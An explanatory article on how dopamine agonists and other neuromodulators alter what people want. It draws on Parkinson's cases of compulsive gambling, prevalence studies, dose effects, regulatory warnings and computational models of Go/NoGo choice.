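# How changes in dopamine and other neuromodulators alter what people want, and what this implies for brain-like AI

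## Dopamine, other neuromodulators and what counts as a change of values

Neuromodulators are chemical signals in the brain that adjust how large groups of neurons respond and learn. Dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine are the best known. Doctors prescribe drugs that alter neuromodulator levels to treat stiffness, low mood or poor attention, and some of those drugs also change what the patient pursues.

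*Psychosis and concurrent impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* describes a man who had played cards with friends since he was 20, about twice a week and without serious losses. He developed Parkinson's disease at 46 and took increasing doses of pramipexole, a dopamine agonist (a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors), along with some levodopa, the standard treatment. At 52 he switched from cards to slot machines, which he played alone, every day and through the night. Within a few months he had put his family's income at risk.

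Doctors call this kind of harmful compulsive behaviour an impulse-control disorder (ICD). In Parkinson's patients, it mainly involves gambling, sex, shopping or eating. The German neurology guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a survey of over 3,000 patients in which 14% had an ICD. It is harder to say whether the drug changed the man's *values*, because that depends on what dopamine does in the brain and on which of several meanings of "values" we use.

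### Slow and fast dopamine

An ordinary nerve signal crosses from one neuron to the next in about a thousandth of a second and either excites or quiets the receiving cell. Dopamine acts more diffusely, altering how strongly neurons respond to their inputs and how easily the connections between them change. A small group of midbrain cells makes it and sends fibres over wide areas. Most of the fibres that matter here end in the striatum, the entrance to the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help to select actions. One cluster of dopamine cells, the substantia nigra, mainly supplies the dorsal (upper) striatum, which serves movement. Its neighbour, the ventral tegmental area, mainly supplies the ventral (lower) striatum, which serves reward and motivation.

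Tonic dopamine, or dopamine tone, is the slowly varying background level. Phasic dopamine consists of bursts and dips lasting up to about a second. According to Deng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, the sub-second signals carry information about reward and surprise, while slower ones relate to movement, attention and motivation. The paper also mentions a signal that peaks around ten minutes after a stimulus, so the two-way split is somewhat simplified.

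The role of the background level of dopamine is less settled. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* (Nair, Guha and colleagues, 2026) summarises one model that treats this tonic dopamine as the opportunity cost of time, meaning the reward a person forgoes by being idle. This loss is greater in richer surroundings, so moving faster is more worthwhile there. Parkinson's patients, who have too little dopamine, move as though their time were worth less than it is, even when moving faster would bring them more reward. If the model is right, a drug that raises tonic dopamine could make a person hurry and pursue more without changing the stored value of any option.

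The other neuromodulators have less clearly defined roles. Noradrenaline rises with alertness, acetylcholine affects attention and readiness to learn, and serotonin affects mood and, according to some evidence, how patiently people wait. Dopamine has by far the longest clinical record of changing what people pursue.

### Learning from surprise

The prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the simplest learning rule, it updates a stored value:

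$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

$V$ is the *learned value* of a cue or an action, based on past experience. $r$ is the reward just received, and the bracket is the prediction error. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the value. Suppose a player expects a slot machine to pay 2 euros, it pays 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The prediction error is 8, and the learned value rises from 2 to 2.8. If the machine kept paying 10, the error would shrink with each play until the player fully expected the 10 euros and learning stopped.

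Phasic dopamine follows this quantity closely. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a reward is larger than expected and pause briefly when it is smaller than expected. Temporal-difference learning, a refinement of this idea, calculates the error by comparing successive estimates of all future reward, so a cue that signals a coming reward can also produce an error.

Deng and colleagues describe an experiment that makes it hard to believe this correlation is incidental. Animals first learn that cue A predicts a reward. They then meet A and B together, followed by the same reward, and learn nothing about B, because A already predicts the reward perfectly and there is no error to learn from. This is called blocking. When researchers used light to switch on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, the animals did learn about B. The artificial pulse of dopamine gave value to a cue that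 would otherwise have gained none, which is the basic reason to suspect that a dopamine drug can do the same.

### Go and NoGo

Neurons in the striatum respond to dopamine through receptors, and two kinds matter most. Cells with D1 receptors project to the output stations of the basal ganglia (the internal pallidum and part of the substantia nigra) and form the Go pathway, which promotes an action. Cells with D2 receptors project to the external pallidum and form the NoGo pathway, which suppresses it. Dopamine excites Go cells and quiets NoGo cells, so more of it tips the balance towards acting. Nair and colleagues trace the effect of losing it: the balance moves towards inhibition, and the person starts movements late, explores less and chooses cautiously. (They also describe a later version of the model with a separate circuit for exploration, so Go and NoGo are not the whole story.)

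D1 receptors also bind dopamine nearly a hundred times less readily than D2 receptors, according to Deng and colleagues, who report that 80–90% of D2 receptors are in a high-affinity state and 80% of D1 receptors are in a low-affinity state. Background dopamine therefore already occupies many D2 receptors but few D1 receptors. A burst of dopamine reaches both kinds, while a dip mostly empties D2 receptors because few D1 receptors had any dopamine to lose. The dip that follows a disappointment therefore acts mainly through the NoGo pathway, and a drug that steadily occupies D2 receptors could weaken its effect.

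### What Parkinson's disease removes, and what the drugs put back

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons unevenly. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) reports that the worst losses are in the part of the substantia nigra that supplies the dorsal putamen, a movement region of the dorsal striatum, while the ventral striatum keeps most of its dopamine supply when the disease begins. A dose that is right for the depleted region may then be far too high for the largely intact one. This idea, which clinicians call the dopamine overdose hypothesis, would explain why a drug taken to improve movement can also affect a patient's gambling.

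The drugs raise dopamine signalling in different ways. The brain converts levodopa into dopamine, which increases the supply that surviving neurons can release. Agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole imitate dopamine at the receptor for hours, whatever the neurons are doing. Enzyme inhibitors slow the breakdown of dopamine. Destination Santé's *Maladie de Parkinson* (2026) lists them alongside levodopa and agonists in its report of a warning from the French medicines agency. Stimulants act at the neuron's terminals. Methylphenidate blocks the transporter that carries released dopamine and noradrenaline back into the cell, and amphetamine also drives dopamine out. Methylphenidate therefore mostly amplifies releases that the brain has timed itself, unlike an agonist.

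Pramipexole and ropinirole act mainly on D2 receptors and the closely related D3 receptors, which are concentrated in regions that serve emotion and reward. Ciccone (2026), in *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*, reports that the United States has approved tavapadon, which instead partially activates D1 and D5 receptors. The aim is to keep the benefit for movement while avoiding side effects that come through D2 and D3. Only data from patients can show whether the drug spares them the gambling.

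### Four things "values" can mean

People use "values" to mean at least four things. The simplest is what a person chooses among several options. The second is what a person feels drawn to, as a gambler is drawn to a lit-up machine. Researchers call this pull incentive salience, or "wanting". The third is what a person enjoys, called "liking", which addiction research separates from wanting. The fourth is what a person endorses on reflection, meaning the desires they would still want to act on after thinking calmly about them. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, discuss this in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have.

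In ordinary life these usually change together, which is why one word covers them all, but dopamine drugs can change some without the others. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe punding, in which patients collect, sort or dismantle objects for hours. Patients often find it unrewarding, yet they become anxious or irritable when someone interrupts. In these cases, what patients choose and feel drawn to has changed without a matching change in what they enjoy.

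What people endorse can also stay the same when what they want changes. Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, interviewed nine Parkinson's patients whose sexual behaviour had changed. One man told them, "I'm interested in things that I was never interested in before". He said he "had to fight with myself" on his first visit to a massage parlour, but he went in. Scanferla and Djamshidian cite a starker case, a patient on increasing doses of pramipexole who adopted cats and then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them, which distressed and confused him. It would be odd to say he had come to value killing cats, though on the second of the four meanings something close to that had happened.

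But Scanferla and Djamshidian note that many patients do not consider their symptoms a problem, and the French agency warns, as Vidal's *Sécuriser l'usage des médicaments dopaminergiques* reports, that the behaviour can develop gradually without the patient being aware of it. The drug may have altered what the patient endorses as well as what he does, or he may never have reflected on his behaviour. He may also know that it is a problem but be ashamed, and Scanferla and Djamshidian find that patients do hide their behaviour for that reason. A clinic interview will rarely distinguish these possibilities, so endorsement is the hardest of the four to measure, though it is arguably the one people care about most.

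A *value shift* is a change in which outcomes an agent chooses when its information and options stay the same. The definition uses choice because we can observe choices in people, rats and machines. It leaves out a patient who has a new craving but never gives in to it, so a full account of a case must also cover the other three meanings.

The clause about information and options matters for a patient who was too stiff to leave the house and goes to the casino after taking levodopa. He has gained an option, and his preferences may not have changed. The case of the man with the slot machines is less clear than it looks. His gambling changed as his symptoms worsened, and Scanferla and Djamshidian point out that Parkinson's patients often withdraw from company and that boredom and loneliness trigger gambling in the general population. Perhaps he now found an evening of cards difficult but could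 still play a machine. That could explain why he switched from cards to machines, but it is a poor explanation for why he gambled all night, every night, while his money ran out.

### Temporary and learned shifts

A *temporary shift* ends when the neuromodulator level returns to normal. The altered level changes how learned values affect a choice, for example by giving more weight to a possible win or less to an effort, but it doesn't change the values. A *learned shift* remains after the level returns to normal because the learned values have changed. Dopamine signals that are too large for the reward raise $V$, which stays high until new prediction errors lower it. Under the simple rule above, a gambler who stays away from the machine never has those errors, so abstinence alone would leave the inflated value in place.

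The cleanest way to test whether a drug changes stored values or acts directly on choice is to separate learning from choosing. In one version, people learn the worth of some options on the drug and choose among them after it has cleared. If they choose differently from people who learned on a placebo, the drug changed what they stored. In the other version, people learn on a placebo and choose on the drug. If they choose differently from people who took only a placebo, the drug acted on choice directly. Experimenters can run both versions with small stakes.

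Doctors treating a patient who gambles have cruder tools. They can stop the suspected drug and see whether the gambling stops (a dechallenge), and sometimes they or the patient restart the drug (a rechallenge). *Drugs-Induced Pathological Gambling* covers reports to the Italian drug-safety system, including one about a 56-year-old man who was diagnosed with gambling disorder one week after starting pramipexole. The dechallenge was positive, but there was no information on a rechallenge, and the assessors rated the drug's role as only "possible".

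A larger set of cases points the same way. *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (Dodd, Klos and colleagues, 2005) describes 11 patients who had recently become pathological gamblers, all of them on an agonist. In seven, the gambling began within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose. In the other four, it took longer to appear and resolved after the drug was stopped. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that one patient called the effect "like a light switch being turned off". This is the pattern we should expect from a temporary shift. Such shifts can also occur in people without Parkinson's disease. *A First Case of Compulsive Amnestic Sleep-Related Shopping Induced by Pramipexole Therapy* (Todd, Schenck and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with restless legs syndrome who shopped compulsively at night, remembered none of it, and stopped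 after coming off pramipexole.

Other cases look more like learning. *Dopaminergic and Clinical Correlates of Pathological Gambling in Parkinson's Disease* (Callesen, Hansen and colleagues, 2013) describes a 56-year-old man who had gambled pathologically for 11 years. At follow-up three years later, his total medication had fallen from 857.6 to 180 mg a day in levodopa equivalents, a scale that converts the various drugs to a common dose. His symptoms had improved, but he was still gambling four hours a day. This suggests a learned shift but doesn't prove one, because he was still taking ropinirole, a dopamine agonist, though his agonist dose was much lower than before.

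Even complete withdrawal of the drug would leave some doubt about whether values had changed. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe the theory that repeated exposure to addictive drugs leaves the dopamine system oversensitive long after the drug has gone. A behaviour could then persist because cues set off too much dopamine, even if no wrong value had been stored. Quick recovery would also be ambiguous, since a learned value might survive unexpressed while dopamine is low. Giving the drug again would help to test this. If the gambling returned at full strength within a day or two, after first taking months to develop, something had probably survived the time off the drug.

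It is also hard to say what is "normal" for someone with Parkinson's. Dopamine falls for years before diagnosis, and *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, a 2014 review, notes that Parkinson's patients are generally described as cautious, rigid and low in novelty seeking. Some of that caution may come from the loss of dopamine. The neurologist Valérie Mesnage, in AFP's *Pour les malades de Parkinson, le délicat sujet des effets secondaires*, credits the drugs with reviving a lost "élan vital", and thinks the impulse disorders grow out of that same effect. Taking a patient off the drug therefore returns him to the untreated disease, in which he may differ from the person he was before he became ill. For the man with the slot machines, there is at least a long baseline, since he gambled for 26 years before his first symptoms and it never disrupted his life.

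## How often dopamine agonists cause compulsive behaviour, and in whom

The case of the man with the slot machines shows that gambling can begin on pramipexole, but not how often it does. Some people his age gamble, shop or overeat compulsively without taking any drug. To find out how often agonists cause these behaviours, researchers have to question many patients, including those who wouldn't raise the subject themselves, and compare those taking an agonist with those who aren't.

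### Four large studies

The 14% figure in the German guideline comes from DOMINION, a survey of 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada, reported in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010). According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, staff randomly selected patients attending scheduled clinic visits and interviewed them about gambling, sex, buying and binge eating. The interviewers did not know which drugs a patient took, so their expectations about agonists could not bias the ratings. They found at least one impulse control disorder (ICD) in 13.6% of patients. Compulsive buying was the most common (5.7%), followed by gambling (5.0%), binge eating (4.3%) and compulsive sexual behaviour (3.5%).

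Among patients on an agonist, 17% had an impulse control disorder (ICD), against 7% of the others, MDedge reported from the congress where the team first presented its results. The odds ratio was 2.72 (17/83 divided by 7/93, where each fraction is the number of people with a disorder divided by the number without one). A drug manufacturer supported the study, which would be more of a worry if it had found no difference.

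DOMINION assessed patients at a single point in time, which probably made agonists look safer than they are. A patient who gambled compulsively while taking ropinirole, then stopped the drug and recovered, would count as a healthy non-user. One who stopped the drug but kept gambling would count as a non-user with an ICD.

A French team avoided much of this by following people over time. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) describes how eight centres recruited patients within five years of diagnosis and had movement-disorder specialists interview them face to face every year. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) gives the main results. Of 411 patients, 20% already had an ICD at the first visit. Among 306 who did not, 94 developed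 one. The five-year cumulative incidence was 46% overall, 52% in people who had ever taken an agonist and 12% in people who never had.

Although 94 of the 306 patients (31%) developed an ICD during the study, the five-year cumulative incidence was 46%. The two figures differ because the researchers followed patients for about three years on average, and some for much less. Cumulative incidence corrects for this by estimating the share who would have developed an ICD if everyone had been observed for the full five years. Each year, about 12 in every 100 patients who had ever taken an agonist developed an ICD, compared with between two and three in every 100 who never had. The second rate is uncertain because, as NEJM Clinician notes, only 46 patients had never taken an agonist. The American Academy of Neurology adds that the patients were fairly young, at 62 on average, and that younger people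 are more likely both to receive agonists and to develop ICDs. The true rate among all Parkinson's patients may therefore be lower.

The ICARUS study in Italy assessed over 1,000 outpatients at the start, after one year and after two. The share with an ICD stayed between 26.5% and 29.3%, but *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (Barone, Antonini and colleagues, 2019) shows that the patients in that group kept changing. In the first year, 9.7% of all patients became new cases and 9.1% recovered. In the second year, the figures were 8.6% and 11.0%. Of the patients who had no ICD at the start, 20.6% had one at a later visit. This is a minimum, because the study missed anyone who developed an ICD and recovered between visits.

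The Luxembourg cohort is the most useful for separating the drug from the disease, because it included 429 people without Parkinson's. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) report impulse control disorders in 15.4% of the 253 Parkinson's patients taking agonists and 6.9% of the 217 not taking them. The rate in people without Parkinson's was 4.6%, not significantly different from the rate in patients not taking agonists. The gap between users and non-users remained among patients over 65 (12.5% against 4.3%), so it does not simply reflect doctors giving agonists to younger people.

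Binck and colleagues also followed 156 patients who either stayed on an agonist or stayed off one for two years. The share with an ICD rose from 7.9% to 26.5% in the 102 steady users and remained at 5.6% in the 54 steady non-users. The steady users started well below the 15.4% for all users. One likely reason is that patients who already had an ICD tended to come off the drug and so left this group. If so, the rise was mostly among people who had tolerated the drug well until then.

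### Why the rates run from 4% to 47%

Two studies from Shanghai show how much the reported rate depends on the method. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, interviewed 217 patients and sent possible cases to a specialist for confirmation, which left nine (4.15%). Zhang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical characteristics of impulse control and related disorders*, gave 142 patients a questionnaire and found ICDs or related behaviours in 31%. The most common were compulsive use of the medication itself (11.3%) and punding (9.2%), neither of which is one of the four main ICDs. Carvalho Neto, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, also used a questionnaire and found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients in southern Brazil, the highest rate at a single visit among the studies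 below.

| Study | Patients | Method | Share with an ICD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weintraub and colleagues | 3,090, US and Canada | Interview, raters blind to medication | 13.6% at one visit |
| Corvol and colleagues | 412, France | Yearly specialist interview | 22.8% at first visit, 47.6% at least once in up to six years |
| Barone and colleagues | Over 1,000, Italy | Interview with a low threshold | 26.5–29.3% at each visit |
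| Binck and colleagues | 470, Luxembourg | One item of a general Parkinson's scale | 11.5% at first visit |
| Wang and colleagues | 217, Shanghai | Interview, then specialist confirmation | 4.15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 142, Shanghai | Questionnaire, wider list of behaviours | 31% |
| Carvalho Neto and colleagues | 90, southern Brazil | Questionnaire | 46.6% |

The threshold matters as much as the format. ICARUS counted a patient as positive after they answered yes to one opening question and one further question about the same behaviour. This is a screening result, and many of those patients would not have met the criteria for a diagnosis. Binck and colleagues say that the most common questionnaire can give up to 40% false positives, partly because it picks up mild symptoms. But questionnaires do not always produce high rates. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease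 with impulse control disorders*, from the Spanish COPPADIS cohort, used a version of that questionnaire that also rates severity, and found ICDs in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of people without Parkinson's.

Estimates also vary because studies measure ICDs over different lengths of time. Point prevalence is the share of patients who have an ICD at a given time, and cumulative incidence is the share who develop one over a period. In the French cohort, point prevalence was 22.8% and cumulative incidence was 46%, among nearly the same patients. Some journalists who reported "half of patients" confused the two.

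Patients also hide their behaviour or see nothing wrong with it, which lowers every reported rate. Laura Boylan, who wrote an editorial on the French study, told the American Academy of Neurology that they may also fail to connect the problem with Parkinson's. Scanferla and Djamshidian add that patients and their spouses often give different accounts. In an online survey of 6,832 patients or relatives by the charity France Parkinson, 37% reported ICDs, rising to 51% after ten years of treatment, according to Vidal. Patients probably conceal less in a survey like that, but self-selection is a bigger problem, since people whose lives the drug has damaged have the most reason to reply.

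The ratio between users and non-users varies less from study to study than the rates do. Agonist users had a little over twice the rate of non-users in both DOMINION and Luxembourg, although the two studies measured ICDs quite differently. In the French cohort, where the researchers counted new cases, the ratio was between four and five. None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so some of the gap could come from differences between the patients. A difference would have to be large to produce a ratio of four, though, and nobody has found one that large.

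### Dose and duration

If dopamine agonists cause ICDs, patients who take more of them should be more likely to develop one. Corvol and colleagues tested this by comparing how well different summaries of a patient's drug history predicted an ICD. The best model used both the average daily dose and the total time on the drug. A dose one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.35 times the odds of an ICD among patients who had taken an agonist for equally long, and one standard deviation more time on the drug with 1.71 times the odds among patients on the same dose.

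Other studies mostly agree that compulsive behaviour increases with agonist dose. In the Brazilian sample, each extra milligram of pramipexole was associated with a questionnaire score about a third of a point higher. Carvalho Neto and colleagues also cite a South Korean study of 1,167 patients in which the risk of compulsive buying, gambling and sexual behaviour rose with agonist dose, but the risk of compulsive eating did not. Binck and colleagues found no effect of the total dose of all dopamine drugs combined, but levodopa made up most of that total in their patients, so the total could easily hide an effect of agonists alone.

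The effect of duration is harder to interpret. Even if a patient's risk were the same every year, the share of patients who had ever developed an impulse control disorder would rise with time on the drug. An odds ratio for duration therefore doesn't show that the drug becomes more dangerous the longer someone takes it. It fits a learned shift, in which each distorted reward adds a little to the stored value of gambling, and equally a constant chance of a temporary shift that starts at an unpredictable moment.

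Another result from the same team is odd at first sight. When patients cut their agonist dose, even by more than half, ICDs remained much more common than in people who had never taken one. Only in patients who stopped the drug did the difference lose statistical significance. Receptor binding offers one explanation. The fraction of receptors that a drug occupies is

$$\text{occupancy} = \frac{C}{C + K}$$

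where $C$ is the concentration of the drug and $K$ is the concentration at which it fills half of the receptors. A drug with a high affinity for a receptor has a low $K$. Suppose that at a patient's usual dose $C$ is ten times $K$ for one kind of receptor. Occupancy is 10/11, or 91%. Halving the dose brings it down only to 5/6, or 83%. If these receptors drive the gambling, half the dose leaves nearly all of the cause in place. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.) A learned shift would also explain the result, if the values have already changed and a small amount of drug is enough to keep the patient acting on them.

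Across a population, the risk of ICDs rises with dose, but patients on low doses can still develop them. According to Vidal, the French medicines agency warned in May 2026 that ICDs can appear at any dose, even a low one, and at any time, even after several years. A doctor therefore can't rule out the drug as the cause just because the dose is low or the patient has taken it for years without trouble.

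### Agonists, levodopa and the D3 receptor

Levodopa seems to carry much less risk than dopamine agonists. Corvol and colleagues ran the same analyses for levodopa and found no significant association with ICDs. Scanferla and Djamshidian put the rate in patients who take only levodopa slightly above that of the general population, with exceptions at unusually high doses. DOMINION found that levodopa use was associated with ICDs independently of agonist use, so levodopa probably carries some risk. Levodopa's characteristic problem is dopamine dysregulation syndrome, in which patients take more and more of the drug.

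There are two main explanations for the difference. One is timing. Surviving neurons still control when they release the dopamine made from levodopa, whereas an agonist keeps stimulating dopamine receptors during the dips in dopamine that normally follow a disappointment. The other is that pramipexole and ropinirole bind strongly to the D3 receptor, and dopamine made from levodopa does not bind to it as selectively.

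The ranking of the drugs gives some support to the D3 account. In Scanferla and Djamshidian's review, pramipexole has the strongest association with ICDs, followed by ropinirole, rotigotine and pergolide, with apomorphine and bromocriptine lower. But the drugs also differ in how patients take them. Rotigotine is a skin patch that delivers a steady amount all day, whereas a tablet makes the level rise and fall several times a day, which may sensitise the receptors. The same review finds lower rates with patches than with tablets, so we can't tell from the ranking whether rotigotine is below pramipexole because of the patch or the molecule.

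Trials of tavapadon, the newly approved drug that acts on D1 and D5 receptors, ought to settle part of this. If D2 and D3 stimulation causes the gambling, patients on tavapadon should gamble no more than patients on placebo. A low count of ICDs in the TEMPO trials, on which the approval rests, would be encouraging, but it would be convincing only if the trials were designed to detect ICDs. At the French rates, 200 patients taking an older agonist for six months would develop about 12 new ICDs, and 200 patients taking no agonist would develop two or three. A trial of that size could detect the difference only if the investigators asked every patient directly, because patients hide ICDs and often don't connect them with the drug. Comparing tavapadon with placebo alone would also not show how it compares with pramipexole, and a six-month trial would miss a disorder that begins in the third year.

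In theory, tavapadon might also increase the pull of a reward by another route, because it strengthens Go signals through D1 receptors. Many patients will take it together with levodopa, which stimulates D2 and D3 receptors anyway. Tavapadon could still be an improvement, but showing this will require large studies of ordinary patients that include interviews.

### People who do not have Parkinson's disease

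Parkinson's disease on its own does not seem to cause ICDs. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that newly diagnosed patients who have not yet taken medication have no more ICDs than healthy people, which matches the Luxembourg result for non-users.

Dopamine agonists also cause compulsive behaviour in people without Parkinson's disease, although the evidence on how often is poor. Doctors prescribe them for restless legs syndrome, usually in lower doses than for Parkinson's, and for prolactinoma, a benign pituitary tumour that makes too much of the hormone prolactin (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*). One British woman, Emma, developed restless legs during pregnancy and later took the agonist ropinirole for it. She told the BBC that something seemed to be controlling her as she gambled and shopped, and she lost at least £30,000. According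 to hirado.hu's *„Tönkretette az életem* (2026), she had listed both her gambling addiction and her ropinirole on a form for her GP's surgery, but her doctor did not connect them. Her husband did, after reading one of the BBC's reports. Restless legs does not destroy dopamine neurons as Parkinson's does, so it is hard to attribute cases like hers to the loss of dopamine.

Aripiprazole is an antipsychotic, a drug for schizophrenia and related conditions. Most antipsychotics block D2 receptors, but aripiprazole partly activates them. *Drug-induced impulse control disorders*, from the French drug bulletin Prescrire, cites an analysis of side-effect reports in the United States. An ICD appeared in 4.5% of the reports about aripiprazole and 7.5% of those about pramipexole. These shares of reports don't directly measure the share of patients who develop an ICD, and publicity about gambling would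 raise both. Even so, it is striking that the figure for aripiprazole comes anywhere near the one for pramipexole, since aripiprazole has a different use and a weaker action at the receptor.

Randomised trials in people without Parkinson's would be far better evidence than reports. Psychiatrists have begun testing pramipexole for depression that other drugs have not relieved, in trials such as Britain's PAX-D. Because these trials randomly assign the drug or a placebo to people who have not lost their dopamine neurons, neither Parkinson's nor doctors' choices about whom to treat can explain a difference between the groups. Detecting an ICD rate of a few per cent would require several hundred participants, asked directly about gambling, sex, shopping and eating at every visit.

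### The overdose hypothesis

According to the dopamine overdose hypothesis, a dose that is right for the depleted dorsal striatum is too high for the ventral striatum. Scanferla and Djamshidian review two kinds of evidence for this hypothesis, and patients without Parkinson's disease provide a third kind.

The first line of evidence comes from brain scans. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to dopamine receptors. When neurons release dopamine, it pushes some of the tracer off, so a drop in the signal measures the release. The scans showed excess release in the ventral striatum, the region the hypothesis points to. Compared with other Parkinson's patients, those with dopamine dysregulation syndrome released more dopamine there after a dose of levodopa, and those with other impulse control disorders released more when they saw cues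 related to rewards.

In post-mortem examinations, Parkinson's patients who had impulse control disorders (ICDs) had less α-synuclein in the nucleus accumbens, the core of the ventral striatum. This protein forms the clumps that mark Parkinson's disease, so the finding suggests that the disease had damaged their ventral striatum less. They also had fewer D3 receptors there. This doesn't fit easily with the simple explanation that the drugs cause ICDs by overstimulating D3 receptors, but the treatment itself may have reduced the number of receptors, since they often become scarcer under constant stimulation.

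Third, if the overdose account is right, people without Parkinson's disease who have an intact dopamine system should be vulnerable to compulsive behaviour at low doses, because they have no shortage for the drug to fill. The cases in people with restless legs fit this prediction.

The overdose hypothesis explains why agonists can cause an ICD, but not who will develop one. Most patients on agonists never do, though nearly all of them have a ventral striatum in better condition than their dorsal striatum, so individual risk factors have to explain the difference. The scans also can't show whether patients with ICDs always released more dopamine in response to rewards or were sensitised by repeated doses. If the ventral striatum loses its dopamine later in the disease, the risk should eventually fall, yet the patients who developed ICDs in ICARUS had been ill for longer than those who did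 not (6.7 years against 5.3). Their doses had probably risen too, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

### Who is at risk

Younger age is the most consistent risk factor after the drug itself. In ICARUS, the patients who developed an ICD were 64 on average at the start, against 67 for the others, and their Parkinson's had begun about four years earlier in life. They were also more likely to be men (71% against 58%) and smokers (14% against 8%). Barone and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 320 patients with early Parkinson's in which younger age predicted new ICD symptoms, while sex, education, depression, anxiety and the severity of movement symptoms did not.

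DOMINION also identified being unmarried, living in the United States and having a family history of gambling problems as risk factors. The Spanish cohort added an impulsive personality before the illness and earlier ICDs. Scanferla and Djamshidian list depression, poor sleep and high novelty seeking. Many of these factors also predict gambling or addiction in people who have never taken a dopamine drug, which suggests that the agonist often amplifies a tendency the person already had. But agonists can also cause compulsive behaviour in people without such a tendency, such as the man with the slot machines, who had played cards for 26 years without harm.

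Smaller studies often find no link with these factors. Neither the Brazilian study nor *Uric Acid and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, a Polish analysis of 172 patients, found a link with sex or age. Samples of this size can easily miss a modest effect. The Luxembourg study, with 470 patients, found no effect of sex and only a minor effect of age at diagnosis.

Surroundings shape the form the disorder takes. Only one of the 42 Brazilian patients with symptoms gambled, while half had binge eating. Carvalho Neto and colleagues point out that legal gambling is hard to find in southern Brazil. In DOMINION, gambling was nearly as common as compulsive buying, the most frequent ICD. The drug seems to strengthen the pull of available rewards rather than create a taste for gambling in particular, and a person's history and surroundings determine which rewards are available.

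### What regulators have told patients

In *Dopamine agonists* (2007), the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, advised doctors to warn patients about gambling and increased libido, which it called possible "rare class effects" of agonists. Three years later the DOMINION study found an impulse control disorder in one in six agonist users. Warnings have since expanded. The European Medicines Agency's revised wording for ropinirole also covers aggression, compulsive spending and binge eating, and asks doctors to consider a lower dose or gradual withdrawal. Pink Sheet's *Dopamine Agonists* reports that the American regulator extended some of its warnings to people with restless legs but refused to require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. Most French leaflets give the frequency as "undetermined", which can mislead patients, and Destination Santé reports that the French agency has had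 to explain that this does not mean rare. The agency puts the frequency for pramipexole in Parkinson's disease at up to one patient in ten.

The BBC renewed attention to the problem in 2026, after more than 250 people had contacted it about addictions that began on these drugs. One pramipexole leaflet listed impulsive behaviour as "uncommon", meaning fewer than one patient in a hundred. According to Patient Safety Learning, the regulator admitted an error, said it would change the word to "common" and began reviewing the warnings on all eight agonists. The manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, replied that the regulator had approved its leaflets. Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's* reports that in 2025 one in four patients on dopamine drugs had no recorded discussion of the risk in the previous year. A minister's written answer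 on pramipexole in April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Parkinson's Disease* (2026), gave no result from the review. The November summary in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *MHRA Safety Roundup* (2026) does not mention agonists. In October, Gould (2026), who had taken ropinirole for restless legs, was still calling for better warnings in *The side effects from dopamine agonists the doctors don't tell you about*. She and three other campaigners have founded a group to press for these warnings.

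## How dopamine level changes the weighing of gains and losses

Some patients stop gambling soon after they come off a dopamine agonist, which suggests that the drug changed how much their learned values influenced their choices rather than the values themselves. Several models of the basal ganglia describe how this could happen. They build on the Go and NoGo pathways and assume that the brain stores two numbers for each action rather than one.

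### Two weights for each action

In 2014 Collins and Frank published Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL), a model in which every action has a Go weight $G$ and a NoGo weight $N$. $G$ is the strength of the connections from the cortex to the D1 cells that promote the action, and $N$ is the strength of the connections to the D2 cells that suppress it. An action competes for choice with a strength of

$$\text{choice strength} = aG - bN$$

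Dopamine excites D1 cells and quiets D2 cells, so a higher background level raises $a$ and lowers $b$, while $G$ and $N$ stay the same. A standard formula called the softmax rule turns the strengths into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{aG_i - bN_i}}{\sum_k e^{aG_k - bN_k}}$$

The agent chooses at random if $a$ and $b$ are both zero, and nearly always takes the option it values most if both are large. So $a$ and $b$ together also act as an inverse temperature, the parameter that sets how consistently an agent picks that option.

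Möller and Bogacz (2019), in *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions*, treat $G$ as the payoff of an action and $N$ as its cost. When a rat presses a lever for food, the effort produces a negative prediction error, which strengthens $N$. The pellet then produces a positive error, which strengthens $G$. Both weights can therefore be large for the same action. Dopamine carries information about need, so a hungry animal should give more weight to the fruit in a tree, and less to the danger of climbing for it, than an animal that has just eaten. van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, define need as the gap between the desired and current levels of a resource, and multiply the reward by it. This is why salt can attract an animal that lacks it and repel one that doesn't. On this account, changes in need shift the weighing temporarily every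 day, and a drug that acts on dopamine produces such a shift without hunger.

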